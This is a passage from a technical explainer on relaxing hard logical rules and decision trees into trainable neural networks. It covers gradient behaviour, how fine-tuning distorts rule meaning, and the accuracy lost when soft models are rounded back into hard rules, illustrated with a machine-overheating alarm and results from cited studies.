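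The minimum always has a gradient, but only for its smallest input. (When two inputs are equal, the derivative is undefined and the software has to pick one.) Van Krieken and colleagues call such functions single-passing, and they proved that any combination of them is also single-passing. A network of a hundred rules built from minimum and maximum would therefore compute all its soft predicates for each example but adjust just one. But the gradient for that predicate is always 1 or −1, so it doesn't fade as it passes through many layers.

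This can also leave training stuck. Van Krieken and colleagues used gradient descent on the degrees of truth of a, b and c to try to make the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)" true. If a, b and c start at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the gradient raises a until it passes 0.5, then reverses and lowers it. The formula never becomes true, although raising b and lowering a would make it true. From random starting points, gradient descent found a solution in 88.8% of cases.

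With the product, the gradient for each condition equals the other condition's degree of truth. Van Krieken and colleagues object that this is not a sensible way to learn, because the gradient is weakest when both conditions are false and need the most correction. *sLTN* (2026), a paper on building logic into neural networks, adds that the effect compounds when many conditions are multiplied. Some papers call this a vanishing gradient, but it is milder than the Łukasiewicz problem, in which the gradient is zero over a whole region.

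Taking the logarithm largely removes the objection. The logarithm of ab is log a + log b, and its derivative with respect to a is 1/a, which doesn't depend on b and grows as a gets smaller. The cross-entropy loss takes this logarithm automatically when the correct answer is "alarm". This helps only if the product is the final output. If the product feeds into another "or", the gradient with respect to a depends on b again.

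The KBANN unit passes some gradient to every condition. It is differentiable and strictly increases with each input, a requirement for connectives that *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) calls shadow-lifting. Minimum and maximum fail this requirement. But the KBANN unit makes "true and true" only 0.88 true, which breaks a basic law that all three fuzzy versions obey.

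Experiments haven't shown one choice of fuzzy operators to be best for every task. In the tests in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025), the product generally performed best among the fuzzy versions, but it missed the best solution in two of ten runs on some tasks that involved adding handwritten numbers. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) also found that the choice significantly affects accuracy when networks learn from rules about sequences of events. Van Krieken and colleagues got their best results by mixing operators in ways that no longer obeyed the usual laws of logic. That may be acceptable if the rules only guide training, but it is a more serious drawback if someone wants to read the rules afterwards.

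### Which versions preserve the decision

Minimum, maximum and 1 − x never change a decision, provided that no soft predicate is exactly 0.5. Daniele and van Krieken (2025), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, give a short proof. In terms of the alarm, it goes as follows:

- A soft predicate is above 0.5 exactly when the input is past its threshold, whatever the width.
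- The smaller of two numbers is above 0.5 exactly when both are, so the minimum agrees with "and".
- The larger is above 0.5 exactly when at least one is, so the maximum agrees with "or".
- 1 − x is above 0.5 exactly when x is below 0.5, so it agrees with "not".

Since each step preserves the decision, so does any formula built from these steps, however long. Ties are an exception because "not" leaves a value of 0.5 unchanged. At exactly 80 °C, "hot" and "not hot" are both 0.5, but the hard rule must make one true and the other false. In *Logic of Hypotheses*, Bizzaro and Daniele (2025) use this result to build networks that they can convert into hard formulas without changing any decision. They note that the product and Łukasiewicz versions don't guarantee this.

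For a single "and", the other versions can only make the rule stricter. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than its smallest factor, so the alarm can't sound unless both conditions are past their thresholds. It can stay silent even when both are past them, as it does at 82 °C and 5.4 mm/s. The Łukasiewicz version requires the degrees of truth to add up to more than P − ½. The KBANN unit multiplies both sides of that inequality by 4, so the two always reach the same decision about a single rule, though their scores differ.

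The vibration needed to set off the alarm now depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Hard rule, minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz, KBANN unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 °C | 5.00 mm/s | 6.41 mm/s | 6.97 mm/s |
| 84 °C | 5.00 mm/s | 5.77 mm/s | 6.20 mm/s |
| 90 °C | 5.00 mm/s | 5.16 mm/s | 5.31 mm/s |
| 100 °C | 5.00 mm/s | 5.01 mm/s | 5.03 mm/s |

The relaxed rule still contains the number 5, but a mechanic who takes it literally will be wrong about some machines that are only slightly too hot. The disagreement between the literal reading and the relaxed rule almost disappears at 100 °C.

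Moving the cut doesn't fix this. When both inputs are barely past their thresholds, the product is only slightly above 0.25, so the cut would have to be no higher than 0.25. But a machine at 100 °C and 4 mm/s scores 0.27, so the lower cut would set off a false alarm.

Longer rules make the problem worse. Suppose a rule has ten conditions and each is 0.9 true, which for temperature means almost 9 °C above the threshold. The product is 0.35, the Łukasiewicz score is 0, the KBANN unit gives 0.12 and the minimum is 0.9. The rule doesn't fire under the first three, although every condition holds comfortably.

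With "or", the errors are in the opposite direction. If two alternatives are each 0.4 true, the hard rule does not fire, but the product version gives 0.64, the KBANN unit 0.77 and the Łukasiewicz version 0.8. A rule set combines "and" and "or", so its relaxed form can miss some alarms and raise false ones.

Rewording a rule without changing its meaning can also change its score. "Hot and hot and vibrating" means the same as the original alarm rule, but at 82 °C and 5.4 mm/s its product score is 0.23 instead of 0.37, while the minimum stays at 0.60. Andreoni and colleagues found a similar pattern in rules about time, such as "do not package until inspection has been completed". All the standard ways of defining one time-related connective in terms of others remain valid with minimum and maximum, but some fail with the product and Łukasiewicz versions. Two engineers who write the same rule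 differently can therefore have different networks even before training.

A logical connective can preserve decisions and still pass a gradient to every input. *∂𝔹 nets* (2023) describes smooth functions designed to do both, using a technique called margin packing. The resulting networks keep exactly the same accuracy when converted to true-or-false logic, but they were less accurate than the Tsetlin machine, which learns logical rules without gradients.

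### Softening a whole tree

A decision tree needs only one more step. Each path is a conjunction, so its soft version is the product of the sigmoids along it, with 1 − σ wherever the path takes the "no" branch. For the machine at 82 °C and 5.4 mm/s, the three paths of the alarm tree become:

- not hot: 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, silent
- hot but not vibrating: 0.62 × 0.40 = 0.25, silent
- hot and vibrating: 0.62 × 0.60 = 0.37, alarm

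The three weights add up to 1, so the machine is split between the leaves instead of going to just one. The product is a natural choice here because the weights would total 1.38 with the minimum and 0.62 with the Łukasiewicz version. If each leaf holds a prediction, the tree's output is the weighted average of those predictions.

A soft tree is harder to follow by hand than a hard one. Tracing a case through a hard tree with a million leaves takes about 20 tests, but in the soft version every leaf has some weight, so an exact answer requires all million paths. Following only the path with the most weight still works for cases far from every threshold, since that path has nearly all the weight, but it can fail for cases near several thresholds at once.

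In *Neural Rule Ensembles*, Dawer, Guo and colleagues (2020) soften tree paths without splitting cases between leaves. They first rescale the inputs so that different units are comparable. They then replace each test with the input's distance past the threshold, or zero if the input hasn't reached it, and multiply the smallest distance along the path by the value at the leaf. Without rescaling, the alarm's distances would be 2 °C and 0.4 mm/s, so the leaf's value would be multiplied by 0.4. They also connect each test to every other input that the tree uses, with initial weights of zero.

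At the start, such a rule is active in exactly the same region as the original path. But it has no gradient outside that region. The machine that overheated at 78 °C gets a distance of zero, so training can't use it to lower the threshold that excluded it. A sigmoid would have made that possible but would have blurred the boundary.

### Kumar's theorems on scores and decisions

*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) examines how hard it is for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units to reproduce a decision tree. Each unit outputs zero if its input sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise, so it adds one bend to the network's output.

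Kumar measures complexity by Radon total variation. For a function of one input, this is roughly its total bending. A straight ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over 4 °C has a slope of 0.25. Its slope changes by 0.25 at the bottom and again at the top, so its total bending is 0.5. If the ramp is 0.4 °C wide, the total is 5. A hard threshold is a ramp with no width, so its total is infinite.

With several inputs, the measure adds up the function over thin parallel slices of the input space and captures how abruptly these totals change from one slice to the next, for slices in every direction. The result corresponds to the smallest total weight that an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer needs to represent the function.

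Kumar proves that hard trees have infinite Radon total variation, whatever the number of inputs. Softening the tests often leaves it infinite. With ramps, the measure is finite for one input but generally infinite when a tree splits on two or more. The same is true of a product of two or more sigmoids on different inputs, such as the relaxed alarm. Blurring the whole tree with a Gaussian (a bell-shaped average over nearby points) makes the measure finite, but Kumar's upper bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

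A network that has sigmoid units and can multiply their outputs represents the relaxed alarm exactly, using two thresholds and two widths. The theorems cover only networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and limited weights. Kumar uses geometric simplicity as a notion of interpretability, but it can be very different from readability. The relaxed alarm is infinitely complex by this measure, even though a mechanic could read all four of its numbers.

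If only the decision matters, a smooth score is enough to represent the alarm rule. Suppose the alarm should sound between 80 and 200 °C and between 5 and 50 mm/s, which is a rectangular box in the input space. Kumar's score is a product of smooth factors, one for each side of the box. Each factor is exactly 1 on the inner side and falls below 1 on the outer side. The score is therefore 1 inside the box and lower everywhere else, so thresholding it at 1 recovers the box exactly. This score has finite Radon total variation. In a product of sigmoids, every extra condition lowers the score even inside the box, because a sigmoid never reaches 1.

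Kumar's score still differs from the hard rule just outside the box. Making the score's sides steeper reduces the average difference if few cases lie near the edges, but it also raises the bound on complexity. With two inputs, the largest term of that bound grows with the square of the steepness. The cutoff is also sensitive to rounding. A machine at 79.9 °C can have a score so close to 1 that a small error would set off the alarm.

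Scores matter as well as decisions if a mechanic uses them to choose which machine to inspect first. The hard rule sounds the alarm for both the machine at 82 °C and 5.4 mm/s and another at 81 °C and 9 mm/s. The first machine scores higher than the second with the minimum, 0.60 to 0.56, but lower with the product, 0.37 to 0.55. The minimum preserves the hard rule's decisions, but that doesn't make its scores a better guide to danger. Neither set of scores is a probability of overheating, because both come from widths that someone chose by hand.

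Checking only the decisions can hide such differences. In Kumar's experiments, ReLU networks learned to recognise a box defined over five inputs. As the hidden layer grew from 8 to 256 units, a weight-based measure of complexity rose from 24.1 to 374.8. Choosing a better score threshold after training could substantially improve a network's match with the true box without changing its scores.

### What relaxation costs before training

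Relaxation by itself does limited damage, because the wrong decisions occur near thresholds and narrower widths shrink the affected area. With widths of 0.4 °C and 0.1 mm/s, for example, the product score at 82 °C and 5.4 mm/s rises from 0.37 to 0.98, and the alarm sounds again. However, narrower widths also weaken the gradient for machines further from the thresholds. Long rules and deep stacks of rules need narrower widths or larger weights, because their small shortfalls add up.

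Simulatability declines somewhat more. Computing the relaxed alarm takes two exponentials and a multiplication instead of two comparisons, although a mechanic can still use the hard rule as a shortcut for a machine that is clearly hot and clearly vibrating. The parts keep their meanings, since the "hot" unit still responds only to the temperature probe and has its midpoint at 80 °C. Grounding is unchanged, so a steam pipe next to the probe would distort the temperature reading equally for both versions.

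Anyone who knows how the network was built can also recover the original hard alarm rule exactly, by reading the thresholds of 80 and 5 from the soft predicates and the "and" from the connective. This is possible because the engineer set all these numbers, and it is no longer guaranteed once gradient descent starts to change them.

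## What gradient descent changes in the relaxed rules

Fine-tuning changes the engineer's thresholds and weights, and it doesn't confine a correction to the part of the rule that caused the error. Suppose a machine at 84 °C and 4 mm/s overheats while the alarm stays silent. Its oil pressure is 1.5 bar, and a mechanic would blame that. The alarm is a KBANN unit with weights of 4 on "hot" and "vibrating" and 0 on the added link from "low oil pressure", a soft predicate with a threshold of 2 bar and a width of 0.25 bar. The three degrees of truth are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.88, and the unit outputs 0.12. One step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with a learning rate of 0.1, has these effects:

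| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "hot" | 4 | 4.06 |
| Weight on "vibrating" | 4 | 4.02 |
| Weight on "low oil pressure" | 0 | 0.08 |
| Bias | 6 | 5.91 |
| Temperature threshold | 80 °C | 79.98 °C |
| Vibration threshold | 5 mm/s | 4.93 mm/s |

The output rises to 0.15. The weight on oil pressure grows the most of the three, because that predicate has the highest degree of truth. But the alarm also becomes more sensitive to heat and vibration, a change the mechanic would not have made.

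Thousands of such steps can leave a rule lightly edited or unrecognisable. The possible changes, from mildest to worst, are:

| Change | Example | How someone could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and widths move | "Hot" begins at 77 °C | Read the new numbers |
| Equal weights become unequal | Heat counts for more than vibration | Compare the weights |
| Links outside the rules grow | Oil pressure affects the alarm | Add up the weights on those links |
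| Degrees of truth carry information | Two near misses set off the alarm | Round them to 0 or 1 and see if the answer changes |
| A unit stands for something new | "Worn bearing" responds to a blocked fan | Inspect the bearings |

### When only the thresholds move

Li, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Explainable Learning with Graph Based Data Assessing and Rule Reasoning*, trained experts' rules for inspecting factory products from camera data. They replaced "and" and "or" with minimum and maximum, and made the thresholds the only trainable part of the rules. Their full system also has a neural network that filters out noisy observations, but they tested the rules without it too:

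| Version | Faulty products caught | All products classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' thresholds | 96% | 28% |
| Trained thresholds | 56% | 92% |

The gain is smaller than it looks because only 182 of the 6,766 products were faulty, so a rule that passed everything would have been right 97% of the time. Training mostly made an overly strict set of rules more lenient, and as a result they missed many more faults. Still, the rules kept their structure, and an inspector could check every change by comparing the old and new thresholds.

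A rule in this condition can still give the wrong reason for a decision. The experts had recorded which observation decided each case, but in a training run that Li and colleagues plotted for the full system, the rules pointed to a different observation at least 39% of the time.

Gradient descent can also move a threshold so far that the test gives the same result for every machine. If the temperature threshold reached 300 °C, no machine would count as hot, and at −50 °C every machine would. Both problems are obvious from the threshold's value.

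Neuro-fuzzy systems, which train fuzzy rules with neural-network methods, have a similar problem: training can change what the words in their rules mean. The rules use terms such as "warm" and "hot", and a membership function gives the degree to which each term fits a reading. Suppose "warm" is a bell curve centred on 70 °C and "hot" is one centred on 85 °C, both with a standard deviation of 5 °C. A reading of 80 °C is then 0.14 warm and 0.61 hot. If training moves the centres to 79 and 81 °C, the same reading is 0.98 warm and 0.98 hot, so the rules for warm and hot machines both apply almost fully. The centres can even cross, which would make "warm" hotter than "hot". The rules would be just as readable, but a mechanic who took the words in their ordinary sense would misunderstand them.

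### From a conjunction to a weighted vote

Suppose longer training changes the alarm's weights from 4, 4 and 0 to 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0, and its bias from 6 to 4.5. With true-or-false inputs, a single condition gives a sum of at most 3.1, so it takes two conditions, which give at least 5.9, to exceed the bias. The alarm now sounds when at least two of hot, vibrating and low oil pressure are true. This rule differs from the engineer's but is easy to read.

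The rule stays easy to read only because the weights are nearly equal. If the weight on "hot" were 5 instead of 3.1, it alone would exceed the bias, and the rule would be "hot, or vibrating with low oil pressure". To see this, a reader has to compare sums of weights with the bias, which soon becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows.

A vote is sometimes more accurate than the conjunction it replaces. For example, Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN's promoter rules on 106 stretches of DNA, of which 53 were promoters. The rules classified none of them as promoters, so they were right half the time. They had come from published descriptions of the most common nucleotide (DNA letter) at each position, and they required every listed letter to match. But no listed letter appears at its position in every promoter. In one region, each of three key letters has a probability of about 85%,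 so if they varied independently, only about 61% of promoters would have all three. The complete rules required many more matches than these three.

Training corrected this. Towell and Shavlik report an error rate of 7.5% on new sequences after training on 80 examples, compared with 50% for the original rules. The trained network accepted imperfect matches, which seems to fit the biology. A promoter is a site where a protein binds to DNA, and binding may require only most of the possible bonds to form.

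Training also made the classifier simpler. The experts' rules required a promoter to have the right "conformation", a set of letter patterns meant to capture the twist of the DNA helix, but after training, conformation no longer affected the answer. Two methods that revise rules directly, without a neural network, also dropped the conformation rules or seldom used them. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the letters outside the two main binding regions matter less than biologists had supposed.

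But nobody could have seen this by looking at the network, which had about 3,000 links. The researchers described training as turning readable rules into a "black-boxish" network, and they learned what training had done only by extracting M-of-N rules from the network afterwards.

### Links that were not in the rules

Most of those 3,000 links began with weights close to zero. If training makes a few of these weights large, a reader can add the new conditions to the rule, but this is harder if many weights grow slightly.

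In a KBANN conjunction, one failed condition leaves the weighted sum 2 below the bias. Each promoter example activates 57 input units, one for each letter. An extra weight of 0.036 on each link from those units would add 2.05 to the sum, enough to activate the conjunction's unit despite the failed condition. Each extra weight is less than a hundredth of the weight on a link from a rule, so a person looking for the important weights would skip all of them.

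Towell and Shavlik saw harm from such links in tests on an artificial problem whose correct rules they knew. They built networks from damaged versions of the rules and trained them. Some networks classified every training example correctly but made mistakes on other examples, because chance correlations had accumulated in the low-weight links. Removing the links restored the correct rule, so in these cases the extra links had made the classifier less accurate as well as harder to read.

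Designers who start from decision trees must choose how many new links to allow. *Neural Random Forests* (Biau, Scornet and Welbl, 2016) turns each tree of a random forest (a collection of trees whose predictions are averaged) into a network with one unit for each test and one for each leaf. The sparse version has only the links needed to reproduce the tree, so a unit that tested temperature can never start responding to vibration. The fully connected version links every unit to every unit in the next layer, with the extra links starting at zero.

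For a balanced tree with 32 leaves and 50 inputs, the sparse network has 287 trainable parameters and the fully connected one has 2,638. Biau and colleagues write that the sparse network "retains some degree of interpretability", while the fully connected one uses the tree only as a starting point. That seems right, although even in the sparse network, the weights that combine the tests can become unequal, which turns each path into a weighted vote among its tests. They report that their networks outperformed ordinary random forests in most situations.

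The neural rules of Dawer and colleagues fall in between, since each test gains links only to the other inputs that its tree uses. As these links grow, the test's boundary tilts. "Temperature above 80" might become "temperature plus twice the vibration above 90", so that a machine at 78 °C passes if its vibration is above 6 mm/s. A reader can still follow one tilted test like this, but a test that combines ten inputs has no natural name. A variant with a second hidden layer can also give a rule a region with dents, which no single conjunction of straight cuts can describe.

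These trained rules made fewer errors than random forests on 13 of 19 data sets, more on one and the same number on five. They made fewer errors than ordinary neural networks on 12, more on two and the same number on five. Their results were not significantly different from those of boosted trees, which are built one after another to correct earlier errors. The gains were largest on a data set with many irrelevant inputs, where the trained rules had an error rate of 10.3%, compared with 26.4% for forests and 45.5% for ordinary networks. Dawer and colleagues call their model more interpretable than boosted trees because it comes from one tree instead of a hundred, but they didn't test this with people. They also didn't report the accuracy of the rules before training, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from fine-tuning.

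Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, do give results from before and after. Their ProLoNets start from a decision tree that a person writes, and improve it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. Each node computes σ(α(w·x − c)), where x lists all the inputs, w gives each input a weight, c is the threshold and α is the inverse of the width. At first only one input has a non-zero weight. Training can change everything in the formula, including α. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the share of games won against the built-in opponent rose as follows:

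| Opponent's level | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% |

Each node began as a test of one quantity, but the program had 193 inputs, so a node could end as a weighted sum of all 193. ProLoNets can also grow. When two new leaves would make more decisive choices than an existing one, the program replaces that leaf with a new node and the two leaves beneath it. No person wrote the new node, so it has no label. In a simulated moon landing, growth raised the average reward from 49,000 to 86,000, but in a smaller StarCraft task it made almost no difference (8,800 without it and 8,900 with it). A designer could therefore have kept the original tree's shape in the StarCraft task and lost almost no reward.

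A network can also copy a tree's structure without its rules. According to Silva and Gombolay, DJINN, a method by Humbird, Peterson and McClarren (2018), uses a tree to decide how many units to create and how to connect them, but learns the tests from scratch. The trained rules therefore have no initial rules to be compared with. A version of DJINN built from the same hand-written StarCraft tree didn't win a single game, which suggests that the tree's thresholds and actions mattered more than its structure.

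### Leakage

The fine-tuned alarm seemed readable as "at least two of three", but that description assumes that every condition is either true or false. Take a machine at 91.8 °C, with vibration of 4.8 mm/s and oil pressure of 2.05 bar. It passes only the temperature test, so the two-of-three rule says that the alarm should be silent. The degrees of truth, however, are 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, and the weighted sum is

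3.1 × 0.95 + 2.9 × 0.45 + 3.0 × 0.45 = 5.6

The sum for this machine is 5.6, which is above the bias of 4.5, so the alarm sounds. Before training, the sum was the same but the bias was 6, so the alarm did not sound.

Another machine at the same temperature has vibration of 2 mm/s and oil pressure of 3 bar. It also passes only the temperature test, but its sum is 3.1 and the alarm does not sound. The two machines match on all three true-or-false conditions but get different answers, so no rule that uses only those conditions, however complicated, can reproduce the unit's answers for both.

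This is leakage, because the two values of 0.45 carry the information that vibration and oil pressure are close to their limits, which the labels "not vibrating" and "oil pressure not low" leave out. Leakage can also prevent an alarm. A machine at 81.6 °C, 5.4 mm/s and 2.55 bar passes two tests, but its sum of 3.9 is too low to trigger it. If all combinations of degrees of truth were equally common, the two-of-three reading would be wrong for about one machine in eight. In practice, the share depends on how many machines are close to their thresholds.

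The relaxed conjunction also leaked, but it could only miss alarms, whereas the two-of-three vote can also add them. The vote may well be a better alarm as a result, because a very hot machine with two other readings near their limits could be in real danger. Gradient descent uses whatever lowers the loss, and readings that fall just short of a limit are often informative. The same problem arises in models that learn human-named concepts as an intermediate step.

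Experiments with KBANN suggest that units made from rules leak less than units added later. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) trained networks to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous genetic material while making a protein. After training, the units made from rules almost always had outputs near 0 or 1. This was less often true of the extra hidden units, which started with weights near zero and no assigned meaning. The researchers sometimes had to steepen these units' sigmoids during training before they could treat the units as true-or-false conditions.

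Those networks had the advantage that their inputs, letters of DNA, were either present or absent, so degrees of truth could arise only in the hidden units. The alarm's inputs are continuous readings, so degrees of truth can arise at the inputs too.

### When a label stops being true

Training can make the label of an intermediate conclusion such as "worn bearing" wrong. Suppose the alarm sounds for hot machines with worn bearings, but some machines in the training data overheat because of a blocked fan. Fan speed is an input, but no rule uses it and no unit represents a blocked fan. Gradient descent can reduce the error by strengthening the link from "slow fan" to "worn bearing". Once the weight of that link exceeds the unit's bias, a slow fan is enough to activate the unit. The alarm is now more accurate, but a mechanic who believes its explanation will replace undamaged bearings.

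Towell and Shavlik warned that when the rules lack a term that the network needs, training modifies existing terms to cover the gap, which "often leads to large shifts in the meaning of terms". But when they examined their trained networks, they found that the meanings "usually are quite stable". They gave no measurements of this stability, and they cited a 1986 paper by Richard Sutton as suggesting that it may not hold in general. Both statements can be true if their rules already had most of the terms that the networks needed.

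Other experiments indirectly support stability. Towell and Shavlik built networks with the same units and links as the promoter network but with random initial weights. These learned more slowly and made more errors on new examples, so the original network must have been using at least some of the information from the rules. On splice junctions, an ordinary network overtook KBANN by about two percentage points when both were trained on the largest available set of examples. One explanation the researchers offer is that the rules kept KBANN from finding a very different solution. If so, the rules' influence on training protects the labels but can also limit accuracy.

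How much a network has to change depends on what is wrong with the rules. In further tests on promoters, Towell and Shavlik damaged the rules before building the network. KBANN still did better than an ordinary network even when they added one irrelevant condition for every two existing ones. It lost that advantage when they reversed 30% of the conditions, and it could tolerate the loss of only about 10% of the rules. This makes sense because training can remove an unnecessary condition by shrinking one weight, but has to distort other rules to replace a missing one. They advised experts that "it is better to say too much than too little". Following this advice should help protect the labels as well as the accuracy, although the tests measured only accuracy.

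Sometimes gradient descent can't repair the rules. In the artificial problem, 7 of 15 damaged versions of one rule produced networks that could not fit their training examples. Swapping a single necessary condition for an unnecessary one was enough to cause this. An ordinary network starting from random weights could learn the same problem from about half of the possible cases.

At the other extreme, a network can lose nearly all resemblance to its rules. Towell and Shavlik describe a system by Katz (1989) that builds new links during learning to skip intermediate conclusions and answer faster. The system corrects its initial knowledge, but nobody can turn the corrections back into rules, because the intermediate conclusions no longer lie on the path from the inputs to the answer.

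### Keeping the rules close to their starting point

One remedy is to make change expensive. Towell and Shavlik proposed adding a penalty to the loss for moving weights away from their initial values:

penalty = λ · Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)² / (1 + (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²)

Here wᵢ is the current weight of link i, wᵢ⁰ is its initial weight, and λ sets how much the penalty matters compared with errors on the training examples. For the alarm's move from 4, 4 and 0 to 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0, the three terms are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.90, so the penalty is 1.90λ. No link can add more than λ to the penalty. Moving one link by 3 therefore adds 0.9λ, while moving three links by 1 each adds 1.5λ. With a plain squared distance, the same moves would add 9λ and 3λ. The formula thus penalises a few large changes less than several medium ones, which suits a reader who wants a short list of corrections.

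The penalty has two weaknesses. It is tiny for very small changes in weights, so the 57 links that could together overturn a promoter rule would add only 0.07λ. It also measures how far the weights move, not how much the rule's meaning changes. If training doubled both of the alarm's original weights and its bias, the true-or-false rule would stay the same, but the penalty on the weights would be 1.88λ, almost as much as for the change from "both" to "two of three". The researchers didn't use the penalty in their 1994 experiments, although they wrote that it had helped in other work.

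In the experiments on rule extraction, Towell and Shavlik used weight decay instead, multiplying every weight by 0.99999 after each example. This discourages the growth of small links, but it also pulls the rules' own weights towards zero. Over 500 passes through 95 examples, the longest training they allowed, decay alone would reduce a weight of 4 to about 2.5.

A stricter remedy is to freeze parts of the network. KBANN lets an expert mark a rule as definitional, which fixes its weights and prevents new links to its unit. In the splice-junction network, Towell and colleagues froze units for facts that training should not change, such as which three-letter sequences count as stop signals. An engineer could freeze "low oil pressure" in the same way if the manufacturer specifies 2 bar as the minimum. A frozen unit always computes the same function, though later units can still use its output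 in new ways.

Thresholds can instead be kept within limits. After every training step, a program could move the temperature threshold back to 75 °C if it had fallen below that, or to 85 °C if it had risen above. But if 70 °C would fit the data better, gradient descent will compensate by adjusting the weights and the other links, where changes are harder to read. A threshold that stays at its limit is therefore a warning that the rule may be missing something.

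Designers can also add spare hidden units to learn information that the rules leave out. Because the splice-junction rules lacked some necessary terms, Towell and colleagues added hidden units that each took 20 neighbouring letters as input and connected to only one output. Accuracy improved, and most of the conditions that these units learned reappeared when the researchers retrained on slightly different data. For the alarm, a spare unit connected to fan speed could learn about blocked fans, so training would be less likely to change "worn bearing". Someone would still have to find out what the spare unit had learned and name it.

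Labels for the intermediate steps are more direct. Li and colleagues penalised their rules for pointing to a different observation from the one the expert had marked as decisive. The penalty also helped the full system find faults. It caught 71% of faulty products with the penalty and 25% without it, at about the same overall accuracy. However, experts have to record their reasons, which takes far more work than recording only their decisions.

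Towell and colleagues also planned to round the weights to a small set of values at regular intervals during training, so that the network would stay close to a form a person could read.

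## Getting hard rules back after training

After fine-tuning, the alarm has weights of 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0, a bias of 4.5, and inputs that are degrees of truth. The quickest way to turn it back into a hard rule is rounding. An engineer replaces each soft predicate with its threshold test, and replaces the unit with the rule it most resembles, "at least two of hot, vibrating and low oil pressure". The resulting rule is easy to read but classifies some machines differently. The soft alarm sounds for the machine at 91.8 °C whose other two readings fell just short of their limits, but the rounded rule stays silent.

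The discretization gap is the change in performance from rounding a trained soft model. If the soft alarm classifies 90 of 100 machines correctly and the rounded one 87, the gap is three percentage points. The two models can disagree even when the gap is zero. If each misclassifies a different 10 machines, they disagree on 20 of the 100. The hard rules would then describe the soft alarm poorly, with a fidelity of 80%. Low fidelity matters less if the hard rules replace the soft alarm, because they no longer need to describe it.

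### Rounding a soft tree

A trained node in a soft tree can mix several inputs, as in "temperature plus twice the vibration above 90". Silva and colleagues turn such a tree into a hard one in four steps:

1. At each node, keep the input with the largest weight and drop the others.
2. Divide the node's threshold by that weight, so that the test applies to the raw reading.
3. Replace the sigmoid with a hard step.
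4. At each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

In the example node, vibration has the larger weight, 2, so the rounded test is "vibration above 45 mm/s". A machine at 85 °C and 6 mm/s has a weighted sum of 97 and passes the original test, but it fails the rounded one, as almost any machine would. Keeping temperature instead would give "temperature above 90 °C", which this machine also fails. If most machines vibrate at about 5 mm/s, the original node behaves roughly like "temperature above 80 °C", which neither rounded test matches.

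Which input rounding keeps also depends on the units of measurement. If vibration were measured in micrometres per second, its weight would be 0.002 and rounding would keep temperature. Putting all inputs on a common scale before training makes the weights easier to compare, but dropping inputs still removes their contributions from the sum.

Silva and colleagues tested their method on control policies, which are programs that choose an action at each moment. The scores are total rewards, so higher is better:

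| Task | Soft tree | Rounded tree | Soft rule list | Rounded rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 |
| Landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) | 97.9 | −88 | 84.5 | −78.4 |
| Tracking wildfires | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 |

Rounding barely affected performance in one control task but ruined the policy in another. Control is a demanding test of rounding because each action affects later situations, so a few wrong decisions can spoil a whole run. When a classifier sorts unrelated cases, each error would affect only the case it was made on.

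### Rounded, distilled and directly trained trees

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of obtaining a hard tree: rounding a soft tree, distilling a neural network into a tree (by training the tree to copy the network's choices), and training a hard tree directly with the paper's own method, SYMPOL. In this table, each cell gives the trained model's reward in validation runs, then the hard tree's reward in test runs. The distilled trees can have up to eight tests on a path.

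| Task | Soft tree → rounded tree | Network → distilled tree | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 → 128 | 500 → 476 | 500 → 500 |
| Acrobot | −89 → −205 | −71 → −75 | −79 → −80 |
| Lunar Lander | −91 → −221 | 256 → −150 | −9 → −57 |
| MountainCar | −4 → −10 | 95 → 96 | 87 → 94 |
| Pendulum | −295 → −1,343 | −169 → −854 | −305 → −323 |

The two numbers in a cell aren't quite comparable, since Marton and colleagues also used the validation rewards to choose training settings. In test runs, the soft trees scored 500, −77 and −124 on the first three tasks before rounding, and rounding lowered those scores by 372, 128 and 97 points. SYMPOL has nothing to round, so its drop on Lunar Lander must have another cause, such as settings that happened to suit the validation runs.

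The CartPole result is far worse than the 499.5 that Silva and colleagues obtained with the same kind of rounding. Silva and colleagues rounded the best agents from a search over tree sizes, whereas Marton and colleagues averaged over five training runs, which may explain much of the difference. An engineer who can train many soft trees and keep one that still performs well after rounding can expect a better result than the average.

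Distilled trees did better than rounded ones on all five tasks, even with a limit of five tests per path. SYMPOL was clearly ahead of both on Lunar Lander and Pendulum and close to the best distilled trees on Acrobot and MountainCar. But an ordinary network scored 241 in test runs on Lunar Lander, almost 300 points more than SYMPOL's tree. The discretization gap does not include this difference, because it compares the hard tree only with the model produced by the same training.

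The rounded trees were also the smallest, averaging 16.5 nodes, counting tests and leaves. SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5, and the distilled trees averaged 60.3 or 291.6, depending on the limit. The rounded trees' small size may be a sign of damage. Marton and colleagues prune every test whose result is already certain, either because an earlier test settles it or because its threshold lies outside the input's range. For example, they would prune "vibration above 45 mm/s" if the sensor never reads that high. On MountainCar, the rounded trees averaged three nodes, which is a single test with two leaves.

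### Networks made of logic gates

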